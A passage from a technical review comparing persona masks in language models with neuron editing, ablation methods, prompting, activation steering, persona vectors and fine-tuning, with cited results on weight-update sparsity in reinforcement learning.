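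The subject matter of the training texts may also explain some of the correlation. Kim and colleagues selected different instructions for each persona, and one of the financial analyst's was to describe how the stock market works. Two personas interested in finance would probably get similar instructions and similar answers, and their masks might both keep neurons that help with financial topics. Learning masks for two characters from the same instructions would help separate personality from subject matter.

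Repeating the search with another random seed gave a similar pattern of overlaps between masks, but this doesn't show that the two runs found the same masks. Kim and colleagues compared the overlaps for all 45 pairs of personas across the two runs and found a correlation of 0.989. The overlaps would have been exactly the same if the second run had swapped every neuron for a different one, consistently across all ten personas. The direct test would compare the analyst's mask from the first run with the analyst's mask from the second.

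Because the persona's description stayed in the prompt, these results show that part of the network is enough to play a described character, but not that a mask can select the character. To test whether a mask can do this, one could apply the analyst's mask with no description in the prompt, or with a description of someone else, and check whether the model still behaves like the analyst.

*DPN-LE*, by Zheng and colleagues, intervenes on far fewer neurons. It uses 1,000 pairs of samples for each trait to compare feed-forward activations when the trait is high and when it is low. It selects neurons that meet criteria for both activation size and Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. It then adjusts their activations while the model runs, without deleting any neurons.

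Zheng and colleagues report that intervening on 0.5% of neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives competitive control of personality and harms reasoning much less than earlier neuron-editing methods. This makes it less likely that changing a personality requires altering a large part of a model. It doesn't show that the chosen neurons are a separate personality module, and Zheng and colleagues also find that neurons are multifunctional and connect personality traits with general knowledge.

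They also isolate separate sets of neurons for opposed traits. The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the traits have separate mechanisms, because the method selects for sets that don't overlap. Even two random selections of 0.5% would have an overlap of only 0.0025. The stronger evidence is that adjusting the chosen neurons changes the personality. The natural control would be to adjust an equal number of random neurons.

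### Why setting weights to zero can mislead

Setting part of a model to zero can change the model's answer even if that part carries no information about the persona or anything else in the text, because zero may be a value that the part never normally produces. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 5, whatever the text, and a later neuron switches on only when it receives more than 3. Setting the first neuron to zero switches off the second and may change the answer, but replacing the first neuron's activation with its average would change almost nothing.

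In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) therefore replaces activations instead of zeroing them. The aim is to find circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. Each test uses two prompts with the same form but different correct answers. To cut a connection, Senthil Kumar replaces its value on the first prompt with its value on the second. Later parts of the model still receive realistic values, but these no longer indicate the correct answer to the first prompt.

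Even with such precautions, the result depends on the procedure. Senthil Kumar notes that earlier studies found that the recovered circuit can change with the data, the scoring method and the way of disabling connections, and that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Senthil Kumar's method trains a small LoRA adapter while it removes connections. Across four behaviours and eight models, it found circuits 8.1 times smaller on average than those found by the strongest existing method for frozen models. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so a small circuit can be partly a product of the search.

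Removing many parts together can also hide what each one does. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of an answer and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter, but removing either one alone shifts the score by 3. A mask tests only one of the many possible combinations of removed parts.

Adversarial ablation tests the combinations that are likely to do the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use it to divide a model's weights into parts:

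1. Split each table of weights into simple pieces that, together with a small remainder, add up to the original table.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this g.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 must stay whole, while a piece with g = 0 can be wholly absent, wholly present or anything in between.
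4. Search for the permitted numbers that change the model's output most, and adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce that change.

If the output survives this search, the supposedly unimportant pieces can be absent in any combination the search can find. In the example with A and B, the search would remove one of them and expose the mistake.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with only 67 million weights. On average, 205 of the about 10,000 pieces in use mattered for any one token. They then attacked the finished decomposition and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160.

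They conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more, though they don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero also made the model considerably worse at predicting text, about as good as the original model was after 12% of its pretraining. Finding parts that fully account for a model's behaviour therefore remains difficult, even when the model is very small.

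Ye's INFP mask would fail this test by design, because restoring every removed weight brings back the original model, which comes out as an ENFJ. Restoring a single feed-forward table was enough to switch one of the preferences. Adversarial ablation is meant to find the parts that produce a model's existing behaviour, but Ye's masks are meant to replace that behaviour. A fairer test would prompt the full model to act as an INFP, find the weights it depends on to do so, and check whether the mask keeps them.

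The test would work on Kim's masks without changes, because the full model already plays the character described in its prompt. An adversarial search would look for settings between the masked model and the full one that ruin the role-play. If it found any, the kept neurons would be sufficient only when particular other neurons were absent.

### Does each neuron have one job?

A mask would be much easier to judge if each neuron had one recognisable function. Researchers could then check whether the functions of the kept neurons fit the persona. The usual view has been that this won't work, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is called superposition.

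In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because they can have different functions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, in 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

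Cammarata explains much of the apparent mixing as generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The uses look unrelated until one sees how the neuron developed. But the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and on what they count as one job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the figure as precise.

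*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, supports part of this view. Shone and Dunlap look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

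A neuron that does one thing at a time can still serve several purposes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Silencing it could therefore affect answers about computer security and about the Bible. A persona mask silences the same neurons on every text, so its effects depend on everything those neurons do across all texts. This may be why the evidence that neurons do one thing at a time is compatible with Zheng's finding that neurons serve both personality and general knowledge.

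The dispute is also about how many neurons a model needs at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the sections chosen for each token raised prediction loss by just 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that that result came from a single model. The post reports a test of 23 models that allowed the same rise in loss for each. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Explaining one prediction may therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if each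 neuron has a clear job.

The choice of texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A neuron that seems to do one thing on ordinary text could do another on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

The dispute applies more directly to Kim's masks than to Ye's. Kim's method keeps or silences whole neurons, so researchers could compare the chosen neurons with descriptions of their functions. Ye's method deletes 60% of the weights that feed each neuron, which can change what the neuron responds to. A description made from the intact model might no longer fit the same neuron in the masked model.

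## How does masking differ from prompting and activation steering?

Prompting and activation steering are simpler ways than masking to change a model's behaviour. Prompting adds a written instruction to the input, and steering adds a vector to the activations. Each of the three methods changes a different part of the calculation, so their effects vary differently from one token to the next.

### One layer, three changes

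Prompting, activation steering and masking each act differently on a layer that computes y = Wx + b. A prompt doesn't change W or b, but it changes the layer's input from x to x + δ, because earlier attention layers mix information from the prompt into later tokens. Activation steering adds αv to the activations, where v is a vector and α is its strength. A mask sets some of the weights in W to zero.

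| Intervention | New output | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | W(x + δ) + b | Wδ |
| Steering | Wx + b + αv | αv |
| Mask | (W ⊙ M)x + b | −(W ⊙ (1 − M))x |

A prompt's effect differs between tokens because δ depends on both the prompt and the token. Basic steering makes the same change at every token. A mask removes the same weights at every token, but its effect still varies because removing a weight matters only when its input is active.

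Consider again the row of weights 0.5, −2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, from which persona A's mask removes the second and fourth. Suppose inputs 1, 3 and 4 stay at 1 while input 2 takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on three tokens. The mask raises the output by 1.9 on average, so a fair comparison is a steering vector that adds 1.9:

| Input 2 | Full row | With steering | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
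| 1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Steering raises the row's baseline output, but the output still depends on input 2. The mask removes that dependence. A prompt could instead change the inputs, for example by lowering input 2 from 2 to 1 on the last token only, which would give outputs of 1.6, −0.4 and −0.4.

A mask therefore does part of what steering does. If μ is the average input, the mask's effect is a constant shift of −(W ⊙ (1 − M))μ plus a part that varies with x − μ. Adding only the constant shifts to the full model would test whether they are enough to produce the persona. If they were, the mask would be an inefficient way to store a set of steering vectors.

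### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt has the same effect as a particular change to the weights. Let a be the output of an attention layer for some token without the prompt, and a + δ the output with it. The next layer multiplies this by W. One can leave out the prompt and get the same result by adding to W the table

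ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ).

For example, let W be the single row (0.5, 2), and suppose the prompt changes a from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The output rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new weights (2.5, 2) also produce 2.5 from the original input (1, 0).

Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector, aᵀ, so ΔW has rank one. Of all the changes that give the next layer the same sums, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

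The theorem requires that a is not zero. Its simple version also leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. With skip connections, the prompt corresponds to a rank-one change in W plus a vector added to a later constant b. Many current models have no such constant, so *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that changes two tables of weights and a scaling vector instead. In tests on Gemma 3 models with one and four billion weights, the altered models without the prompt gave almost exactly the same next-token scores as the originals with it.

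The weight change equivalent to a prompt is very unlike a mask, so it doesn't show that a prompt selects a subnetwork. It is different for every token, and Goldwaser and colleagues recompute it for each word the model writes. In the example above, a token with a = (0, 1) gets an output of 2 from both the old and the new weights, so the change made for the first token has no effect on this one. A mask stays the same for every token, and the change it makes to W usually has a high rank because it removes weights scattered across the table.

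Dherin and colleagues note that the equivalence also holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. It follows from the way attention feeds the next layer, so it isn't evidence that training stored a persona there.

A single weight change that can be reused across inputs has to be an approximation. Dherin and colleagues fitted one ΔW to the changes for up to 100 example inputs and found that, with enough examples, it also worked well on new inputs. They tested this only on a one-layer model trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a similar method that fits a fixed vector, which is a form of steering, and a fixed table, which is a lasting change to the weights.

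### Prompts affect some tokens more than others

Prompting can also be seen as a kind of steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models write answers with a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. They then ran the same answers through the model without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at every token.

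They therefore designed a vector whose strength varies. It changes the activations h to

h + α · ReLU(w · h + c) · v

where w and c are learned. At tokens where w · h + c is negative, nothing happens. Heyman and Vandeputte train the vector to imitate a prompt, and report that it beats existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compares well with prompting on two of them.

A mask's effect also varies between tokens, which could be an advantage over steering with a constant vector. Testing this would require checking whether a persona mask and a persona prompt have their largest effects at the same tokens.

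### Choosing neurons for each input

Even without a mask, a model doesn't use all its neurons on every text. In a layer with ReLU, a neuron that receives a negative sum outputs exactly zero, so its outgoing weights contribute nothing for that token. *Deja Vu* (2023) used this to speed up language models. A small trained predictor estimates which parts of the model are needed for the current input, and the computer skips the rest. This more than halved response times compared with the best existing system, without reducing quality.

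Newer models mostly use smoother activation functions that rarely output exact zeros, so skipping neurons does more damage. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* by training the model and the predictor together. The predictor, a model with 302 million weights, scores every feed-forward neuron based on the user's prompt. The main model then uses only the highest-scoring neurons for the whole answer.

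Using only three billion of its nine billion weights, the model beat an ordinary three-billion-weight model by 8 points on coding and 5 on mathematics, and performed almost as well as the full model. Prompts that needed similar skills or knowledge produced very similar masks.

Hou and colleagues also used a task description to choose one mask for all requests of that kind, and performance held up well. This is close to a persona mask, except that the model's weights had been trained extensively to work with masks.

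Selecting behaviour "without prompting" means choosing the mask in advance, independently of the user's request. The request still determines which of the remaining neurons are active.

### Persona vectors

The closest rival to a persona mask is the persona vector, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as follows:

1. Give a strong language model the name and description of a trait, and have it write pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it.
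2. Have the target model answer questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the words of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for answers that suppress the trait from the average for answers that show it. The result is the persona vector v.
5. Remove the instructions and add αv to the activations at every token.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues made vectors for both ends of five personality dimensions. For nine of the ten vectors, the measured trait changed almost in proportion to α. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

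A persona vector can also be used for measurement. The more the model's activations point along v just before it starts to answer, the more strongly the answer tends to show the trait. There is no obvious way to use a mask for this kind of measurement.

Steering can also be conditional. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles. When the activations fall below a threshold along this direction, their method adds just enough of it to bring them back to the threshold. Otherwise, it changes nothing. In long conversations with a simulated user in distress, the method reduced the model's drift towards harmful replies.

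### What steering costs

Vectors leave every weight in place, but they can still harm the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. The aim was to make answers express a given concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the question, and for fluency. These are the changes in the smaller model's scores, compared with the same model without any intervention:

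| Method | Concept, English | Relevance, English | Fluency, English | Concept, other languages | Relevance, other languages | Fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +1.03 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Prompt from a fixed template | +0.77 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.87 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors, all layers | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +1.34 | −0.58 | −0.05 |
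| Difference of averages | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.31 | −0.61 | −0.58 |

Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors produced answers that expressed the concept more strongly than those from the best prompt, but strayed further from the question. Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects, covering knowledge, mathematics, safety and writing quality. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, the side effects generally grew as the concept became stronger.

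Persona vectors use the method in the last row. It may perform better than this test shows, because Yang and colleagues steered at the same layer for every concept, whereas makers of persona vectors choose the layer that works best. Yang and colleagues also directly measured how well each method changes only the intended behaviour, and found that well-written prompts did better than steering. This conflicts with a survey from earlier in the year, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which rated steering as better than prompting in this respect.

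A second experiment looked at how strongly one can steer before losing too much ability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used four chat models with seven or eight billion weights and seven behaviours, and steered each behaviour up and down, giving 56 cases. In each, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three standard tests within a limit, then checked the result on new questions:

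| Largest loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the chosen strengths, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

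Other abilities declined more than those measured by the three protected tests. With a limit of three points, perplexity rose by 6.6% on average and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points, though the mathematics test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 cases. Ye and colleagues checked their masks on two of the protected tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. Small losses on those tests would not rule out larger losses in other abilities.

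Raj also found that control over multiple-choice answers did not always extend to free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score of written answers from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. But the score for invented content rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Persona masks could have the same problem.

Steering can also affect safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that adds a persona vector during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less towards the unwanted trait, and removes the vector afterwards. The method had been recommended because it preserved MMLU scores, but Tang and colleagues found that it still changed how the models refused requests, and that the size of the change depended on the trait.

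### Does a mask need no external knowledge?

Ye and colleagues contrast their masks with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning, which they say rely on "external knowledge". But their method needs texts that someone has labelled as typical of the persona. Those texts describe the behaviour, as an instruction in a prompt would.

Together, the texts can also be much longer than a prompt. A set of 128 texts, each up to 512 tokens long, can contain as many as 65,536 tokens, while "answer as an introvert" takes fewer than ten. The procedure discards most of this detail by reducing the texts to one average activation for each input. Adding more texts still improved the role-play scores, as would be expected if they supply information about the character.

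A mask sets some weights to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and needs no instruction while the model runs. A prompt doesn't change any weights, but "answer as an introvert" works only if the model already has some idea of what introverts are like. Persona vectors also start from a description, which a language model turns into instructions. All three methods draw on what the model has learned and need someone to specify the behaviour. With a mask or a vector, this is done before the user interacts with the model.

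### When would a fixed mask be better?

| | Prompt | Steering vector | Fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text input only | The model's activations | The model's weights |
| Data | A description or a few examples | 72 pairs of answers for Yang, 204 to 900 for Raj | 128 texts for Ye, 20,000 examples for Kim |
| Storage, for seven billion weights | Usually a few kilobytes | About 8 kilobytes for one layer | About 0.8 gigabytes for a mask over single weights |
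| How to undo it | Delete the instruction | Stop adding the vector | Switch the mask off, if the full weights are still there |
| Adjusting the strength | Reword the instruction | Change α | Keep a fraction γ of the removed weights |
| Combining behaviours | Add instructions, which may conflict | Add vectors, with uneven results | Mix masks, with little evidence so far |
| Side effects | Smallest for their effect in Yang's comparison | Grow with strength | Potentially severe at high sparsity, often small for tiny deletions |

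Prompting is the easy choice for most users, because it needs no access to the model's internals and a prompt takes seconds to change. Prompts and steering vectors also suit a service that offers many personas at once. Both leave the model's weights unchanged, so a GPU can process requests from many users together by multiplying all their activations by the same weights. If each user has a different mask, the weights differ between users and the GPU can't batch their requests in the usual way.

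A fixed mask makes more sense when one persona will serve every request, particularly on a phone or laptop. Removing whole neurons makes the model smaller and faster, which neither a prompt nor a steering vector can do. Hou and colleagues cut the wait for the first word by up to 57% by using three billion of a model's nine billion weights. A mask would also remove the need to process a long persona description with each request, if the mask worked without one.

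Masks may also be more reliable than prompts, because a user can write text that overrides an earlier instruction but cannot restore a missing weight. The persona is still not secure, since a masked model may follow a request to play someone else. Ye and colleagues did not test whether it would.

Neither prompting nor pruning is clearly better at removing a behaviour. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, a prompt reduced sycophancy more than pruning did in Llama, but less in Qwen.

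For giving a model a persona, the most useful comparison would be between masks and persona vectors. Ye and colleagues did not use steering as a baseline, and Yang and colleagues did not include masks among their 23 methods. A fair test would make the mask and the vector from the same texts, use an instruction-tuned model with a well-written prompt as the baseline, and include random masks and random vectors as controls. It would adjust each method until all of them reduced the model's general ability equally. Raters who didn't know which method had produced each answer would then judge how well the free text fitted the persona.

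## How does masking differ from fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can move a weight to any value, while a mask can only keep the weight or set it to zero. In a single layer, fine-tuning replaces the weight matrix W with W + ΔW, and training chooses every entry of ΔW. Applying a binary mask M is the special case ΔW = −W ⊙ (1 − M). Fine-tuning should therefore do better, and it did so by up to 9 points in the persona tests of Ye and colleagues. But they computed their masks from average activations on 128 texts, and masks trained directly on a task have come much closer to fine-tuning.

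### Learned masks on BERT

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, compared the two methods on BERT, its better-trained successor RoBERTa and a smaller version called DistilBERT. They gave each weight a trainable score and kept the weight if its score was above a threshold. The weights themselves stayed frozen, including the random ones in each task's new output layer. Training began from a random mask that removed 5% of the weights in the masked layers. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

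| Task | Training examples | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,500 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| Finding names in a text | 15,000 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| Is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
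| Choosing the likeliest continuation | 113,000 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

With BERT, masking and fine-tuning scored within 0.7 points of each other on all eleven tasks. With RoBERTa, masking scored lower on all eleven, usually by less than two points but by nine on RTE. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RTE's small training set may partly explain the nine-point gap, though BERT showed no such gap with the same data.

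On two tasks, Zhao and colleagues blended the weights of a masked model with those of a fine-tuned one in varying proportions, and accuracy stayed nearly constant throughout. By the test that Frankle and colleagues had used on image networks, both methods had found solutions in the same region. The masks were much less consistent, since different random starts gave different masks with similar scores.

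Masking's main practical advantage was storage. Four masked models shared one copy of BERT's weights and took up 474 megabytes, compared with 1,752 for four fine-tuned models.

These masks remove far fewer weights than Ye's. Starting with 3% to 10% of the weights removed generally worked well, but starting with 95% removed worked badly. Finding the masks also took thousands of labelled examples, so the search was itself a form of training.

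### Masks on larger models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, used masks after fine-tuning instead of in place of it. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights until further training made them worse. They then froze the weights and used the same data to learn which 10% to remove from a group of about four layers:

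| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | Qwen3-14B, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 55.9 | 17.6 | 81.0 | 45.2 |
| Best fine-tuned | 76.8 | 59.6 | 85.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned for longer | 74.4 | 57.5 | 83.6 | 68.5 |
| Best fine-tuned, random mask | 74.9 | 58.8 | 83.8 | 64.5 |
| Best fine-tuned, learned mask | 77.3 | 65.6 | 86.9 | 76.8 |

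The learned mask improved on the best fine-tuned model in all 24 comparisons, across six tests and four models. The comparison somewhat favours masking, because Zhang and colleagues tried several groups of layers before choosing one for each model and subject, but did no such search for fine-tuning. Most of the ability still came from fine-tuning. In mathematics, for example, fine-tuning added about 21 points to Llama's score and the mask added half a point.

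A later paper by the same group, *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), skips the fine-tuning. It adapts pretrained language models to answer questions about pictures, mainly by using a soft mask, which multiplies each weight by a learned number between 0 and 1. With a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the soft mask scored 66.5% on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, against 65.6% for full fine-tuning and 65.3% for LoRA. It also did better on the five other tests.

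A soft mask can scale every weight separately, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to switching weights off. But masks of ones and zeros also worked on the smaller models. In a model with half a billion weights, removing 0.05% of the weights covered by the mask raised the GQA score from 5.7% to 59.1%, slightly above the 57.8% from fine-tuning. Removing 0.1% gave only 53.0%, so the score depends heavily on how many weights are removed. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the expected form of answer, since the model scored 3.2% on a multiple-choice science test before adaptation, far worse than guessing.

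Training a mask this way saves little memory, because every masked weight needs its own trainable score. Fine-tuning the half-billion-weight model took 61.2 gigabytes, and training a soft mask over its attention and feed-forward layers took 55.1 gigabytes.

### Grafting a few fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning can itself be sparse, in the sense that only a few of its changes matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on a task and then searched for a small set of weights to copy back into the original. If γ is one for the weights they copy and zero for the others, the grafted model is

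θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pretrained

Copying about 0.01% of the weights from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained model recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance, with no further training. The other weights kept their pretrained values and remained in use.

Fine-tuning changed far more than 0.01% of the weights. The graft shows that most of those changes were unnecessary for the task, but obtaining the values to copy requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

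### Which weights does reinforcement learning change?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, including methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged, even though all the weights could be changed.

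The changes were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the weight matrices. They also had almost full rank, unlike a LoRA update, whose rank is low by design. Mukherjee and colleagues call the changed weights a subnetwork, and they tested it in two ways.

Repeating the training with all weights outside the subnetwork frozen produced models that did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% in one experiment and 72.2% against 69.8% in another. In the second experiment, 90.5% of all weights ended within 0.00001 of their values after the original training. About 80% had to match because neither run changed them, so only about half of the weights in the subnetwork can have matched. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all of them did.

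In one study, separate fine-tuning runs changed more of the same weights than expected by chance. With a different random seed, 60.5% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the shared weights made up 59.1% of those changed in one run and 33.2% of those changed in the other, against 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

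Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text similar to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged. Learning from pairs of better and worse answers changed over 90% of the weights when the model had no earlier training on similar text. Removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made almost no difference to the sparsity.

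### How rounding makes the changes look sparse

According to later work, much of this apparent sparsity comes from the way computers store the weights. Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. If a change to a weight is much smaller than this gap, rounding leaves the weight as it was.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. A weight has to change by more than roughly 1/256 of its size before its 16-bit value changes. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, while a typical step at their learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) is about 0.000003. The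 weight would have to move in the same direction for about 13 steps to change that much.

Those steps can add up because training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. If it updates the 16-bit weights directly, rounding discards the small changes. Training this way needs a larger learning rate to compensate, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

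Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to bfloat16. Mukherjee's group had counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, which misses real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. In the recount, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning between 0.6% and 19%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but in some models it changed well over half of them.

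When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite research in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. The sparsity is real in the published 16-bit model, which is the one people run, but it doesn't mean that training had no effect on the other weights.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only amplifies a deeper pattern, which they explain in three steps:

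1. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's answers only a little, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers these small changes away from the "principal" weights, those that contribute most to a table's strongest effects on its inputs.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the places that training favours stand out.

Five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed similar sets of weights. In one block of layers, the Jaccard overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues then rearranged some layers in a way that preserved what the model computes. When they trained the rearranged model, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, so the location of the changes depends on the pretrained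 weights.

Some of the overlap between runs probably comes from rounding. A smaller change is enough to move a small weight to a new 16-bit value, and Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance predicts. Every run from the same model starts with the same small weights, so the visible changes would tend to fall on the same ones.

### Training a random 1% of the weights

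If reinforcement learning tends to change the same weights, those weights may be special. Adewuyi and colleagues tested this by training only randomly chosen weights. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems and sort names alphabetically, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each answer.

Adewuyi and colleagues drew 20 random subsets, each with 1% of a model's weights, and trained only those weights in a separate run for each subset. They count all 20 runs as successes, though elsewhere they write that "nearly all" matched or beat full training. The subsets had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as chance predicts. From this they propose the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis, which holds that a pretrained model contains many small subsets of weights that are each enough for reinforcement learning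 with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Performance stayed close to that of full training when as few as about 0.05% of the weights were trained. It dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model, and collapsed below that. Smaller subsets also needed much higher learning rates, 100 times higher at 1%, and training failed more often.

Their explanation is that each step only needs to change the model's behaviour in a few independent ways. Suppose just two features of the answers matter. Raising weight 1 by one unit shifts them by (1, 2), raising weight 2 shifts them by (3, 1), and raising weight 3 shifts them by (2, −1). To shift the features by (4, 3), training can use any two of the three weights:

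| Trainable weights | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Change in weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | +2 | −1 |

No single weight is enough. More generally, if r features matter and each depends on many weights, almost any subset of weights works if its size exceeds r by a large enough margin.

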